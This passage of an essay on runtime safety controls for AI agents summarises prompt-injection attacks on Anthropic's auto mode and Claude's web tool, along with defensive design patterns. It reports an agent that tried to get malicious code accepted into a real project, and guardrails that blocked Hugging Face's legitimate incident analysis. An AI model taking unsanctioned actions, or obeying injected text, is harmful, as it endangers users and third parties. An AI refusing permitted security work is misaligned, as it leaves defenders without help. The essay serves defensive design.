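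The best argument for automated controls is that relying on human approval may be worse. Willison reports an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether an action can proceed, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Still, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day.

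Auto mode can also fail. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on it that he says worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's command.

A control is especially likely to create false assurance when its owner responds to it by giving the agent more access. A classifier that stops 89% of harmful actions misses 11%, so if the team then lets the agent attempt nine times as many risky actions, almost all of the benefit disappears. Companies should therefore decide what an agent is allowed to access as if the classifier didn't exist.

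### Better design instead of better filters

Many engineers would put their effort into limiting what the agent can do. David C sets out this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Developers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so prompt injection may never be preventable in the same way.

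David C warns that no product or appliance can fully remove the risk, and recommends fixed limits on what the system can do. Under one suggested principle, a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. While the kettle shop's agent reads a stranger's email, it could do only what that stranger could do on the shop's website. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

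*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from universities and from companies including Google and IBM, describes six ways to build such limits. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

In the simplest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A customer-service bot, for example, could only send a link to the customer's last order or to the password page. In another pattern, a separate model reads each file and answers only "invoice" or "not an invoice". A malicious file can still cause this model to mislabel it as an invoice, but it can't make the main agent email the company's other files to an attacker. CaMeL, which separates the plan from untrusted data,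 is a more flexible version of the same idea.

Willison gives similar advice. An agent is in danger of leaking data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, so he recommends removing at least one. He considers outside communication generally the easiest to remove.

This is a good objection to relying on filters, but it only partly counts against the proposal. Policy enforcement outside the model still has to stop the model that reads files from using other tools. The patterns also leave gaps. If an agent's fixed plan is to email today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient but can change the message. The patterns don't suit agents that have to do almost anything, such as a general assistant to which users add their own tools.

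Exact limits can have gaps too. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used the permission for linked pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed that permission. It could close this gap completely, but it probably couldn't protect a model against every possible wording of an attack.

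### Over-blocking

When everyone uses a control by default, its false positives affect everyone. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

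In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng takes this as evidence that open models make defence easier. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts, but would emphasise responsible use more than making the tool itself safe. Hugging Face concludes more narrowly that companies should have a model of their own ready before an attack, and says the episode isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

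SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes a similar view from Diana Kelley of Noma Security, a vendor. She says the problem was that no leading provider offered legitimate investigators a verified way past the guardrails. Vetted access of the kind Anthropic later expanded could help, but a company would need to get approval in advance, because it can't wait a week for it during an attack.

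The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter when a system is uncertain or suspects an attack. This would interrupt ordinary work less often, but it would have made things worse for Hugging Face, because its logs described an attack and therefore looked like one.

Exact rules cause less trouble when they suit the task. Hong and colleagues found that agents completed at least as many tasks with such rules as without them, and FORGE's rules raised average success in customer service. By contrast, Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix sells observability software, writes in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring human approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents. He would let read-only queries run automatically and require approval only for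 actions that are irreversible or could affect many systems.

### Privacy

Monitoring requires records, which can be more sensitive than the action being monitored. David C suggests that companies may need to log a model's full inputs and outputs. For a chatbot, those logs could include a user's questions about an abortion, a debt or an affair.

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, which is a real reason to keep records of them. Anthropic at first made Fable 5 unavailable to customers that allowed no data retention, but it has since relaxed this rule.

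The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention to select businesses, but not to people with consumer accounts. Even those businesses should ask what "zero" covers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask about metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and about who holds the encryption keys.

Stored conversations also interest the police. The digital-rights group EFF argues that US authorities need a warrant to get them, and that people would use AI less freely without that protection. Providers also face pressure to disclose conversations. According to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), OpenAI's automated systems pass threats to life to human reviewers. The private company then decides which conversations to report to the police, and in one case it decided not to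 because it found no evidence of imminent planning.

Many runtime controls don't need access to the conversation. A daily refund cap, for example, needs only the card, the date and the amount. He and Yu go further by replacing identifying details with stand-ins before the text reaches the model, which can then plan an action on a server without receiving its address. A company can adopt controls like these with little loss of privacy. If it also stores full conversations, it should justify that separately and set a short time limit, because the case for a refund cap doesn't justify keeping a year of private messages.

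### Who decides what people may ask?

If most AI traffic passes through a few companies' filters, those companies decide what millions of people can ask and write. Each decision may be reasonable, but a novelist or virologist whose request is blocked has little chance to appeal. A government can use the same filters for its own purposes, as China does with political content. Ng fears that companies will use safety arguments to win rules that hold back open competitors.

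The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* describes a related dispute about restricting models themselves. Critics say such restrictions hurt competition and research while preventing little harm. The institute finds many of these criticisms compelling but doesn't try to settle the debate. The same criticisms apply to a compulsory shared filter, because a small developer would have to pay for it and accept its mistakes.

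Supporters can reply that only a central provider can detect one attacker using accounts at twenty companies. People can also switch to another provider or an open model. That choice saved Hugging Face's investigation, but attackers have the same choice, so preserving it helps them too.

The objection is much weaker against limits on actions. Few people would consider it censorship if a bank's agent needed approval for a large transfer. A rule about which subjects a model may discuss affects far more legitimate activity, so a shared service that enforces payment limits shouldn't automatically be allowed to filter conversations.

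### Does it weaken work on the model?

A developer that can add a filter may spend less on training the model itself to behave well. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the filter, while removing the training takes more work.

Some harms are also better handled by training than by runtime controls. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because no context makes it acceptable. Cullen O'Keefe argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules excluding either are unhelpful.

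*The factory-gate fallacy* raises the opposite concern by criticising the idea that people who understand AI safety should mostly work at the few laboratories that build leading models, as if everyone else merely connected to a finished product. If this criticism is right, more work outside the model would correct an imbalance.

There is little public evidence on whether runtime controls lead developers to neglect the safety of the model itself, because developers don't publish how they divide their safety budgets. Anthropic relied on classifiers to release a model it otherwise considered too dangerous, but it has also kept training its models to resist prompt injection, so both kinds of work can grow together. As a safeguard, developers could publish test results with the runtime controls switched off as well as on, which would reveal any neglect of the model.

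### Will better models make the checks unnecessary?

Newer models break fewer rules. In Hong and colleagues' customer-service tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. In a challenge that Willison describes, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet".

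Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its newer models with auto mode on, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, a company whose agents read 10,000 hostile messages a year could have about 40 successful attacks. The test also measured the model and the control together, so it can't show that the control is unnecessary.

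More capable models can also create new risks. In a July 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and switched off their cybersecurity classifiers. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute knows of no resulting harm. Most weaker models probably couldn't have sustained such an effort.

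Even a perfectly obedient model would still need limits. Companies put spending limits on honest, competent employees because people misunderstand requests and criminals steal passwords. An agent may also lack current information, such as a change the shop made to its refund policy that morning. Better models reduce the need for an expensive filter that reviews every message, but they barely reduce the need for a payment cap.

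### Two middle positions

One compromise is to require runtime enforcement for irreversible actions and leave content filters optional. Koch offers criteria for choosing those actions. A rule suits runtime enforcement if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear and needs little human judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the control can leave a clear record.

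Koch applies this test to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule requiring human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros passes easily, because the software has the amount before the order goes out. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly doesn't, because fairness takes judgement. Koch would handle that requirement through the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

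The compromise gives up little protection against the most expensive mistakes of ordinary business agents and avoids most disputes about speech. But words can also do irreversible harm, as when a chatbot encourages someone to take an overdose. A few severe kinds of content therefore need a compulsory check too, even though this check will make more mistakes than a payment limit.

A second compromise is for companies to use the same formats for tool calls, approvals and logs, while each runs its own controls or chooses a supplier. OpenTelemetry shows that competitors can agree on common formats. This arrangement would limit any one operator's power, and a compromised gateway would affect fewer companies. But it wouldn't ensure that anyone turns the controls on, and a small clinic may have nobody to run them.

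The two compromises fit together well. A rule could require enforcement for certain actions while common interfaces let each company choose who provides it.

### A writing assistant, a triage tool and a payment agent

The following table applies that combination to three systems. The hospital tool reads patients' messages and suggests how urgently staff should respond.

| | Writing assistant | Hospital triage tool | Payment agent |
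|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory limits | No sending or sharing without the user | No closing a case or lowering a nurse's urgency rating | Spending caps, known recipients, approval for large sums |
| Content filter | Optional, except for the most severe harms | Chosen and tested by the hospital | Optional |
| Default records | Sharing actions, not drafts | Ratings, changes and reasons, held by the hospital | Every payment and decision |
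| If a check fails | Keep editing, stop sharing | Send the case to a nurse | Hold the payment |

The case for the full proposal is weakest for the writing assistant. Users can read and undo its edits, and a strict filter would obstruct crime novels, news reports and angry letters. The assistant still needs protection from hidden text like that in the Copilot case. A limit on sharing wouldn't stop that attack, because users pass the infected document on themselves. The software could remove invisible text from source documents and highlight every passage it adds. These steps would make the attack harder to hide and wouldn't require anyone to judge the user's opinions.

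The triage tool is the hardest of the three to safeguard. Its worst mistake is to classify an urgent case as routine, and no exact rule can recognise every emergency. For example, a hospital can send every message that mentions chest pain straight to a clinician, but that rule would miss a patient who writes "there's an elephant sitting on me". People therefore have to review samples of the cases that the tool classifies as routine, because the missed emergencies will be among them.

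A provider's general filter could harm patients by blocking messages about overdoses, self-harm and sexual injuries, which the triage tool has to read. If it blocked five of 1,000 messages a day, those five could include some from the patients who most need help. Blocked messages must therefore go straight to a nurse, and the hospital needs some control over the filter's settings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing a user's original words from the model's context once they are no longer needed, including in a diagnosis chatbot. In triage, the nurse should still get the original message, because a summary may omit an important detail.

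The case for treating controls as core infrastructure is strongest for the payment agent. Its mistakes are expensive, and its main rules are exact and can usually be checked without reading private conversations. The payment service itself should enforce the limits by default, outside the agent's control, and raising them should require two people. The company can then add or remove a prompt-injection filter as models improve, without changing how much money a successful attack could take.
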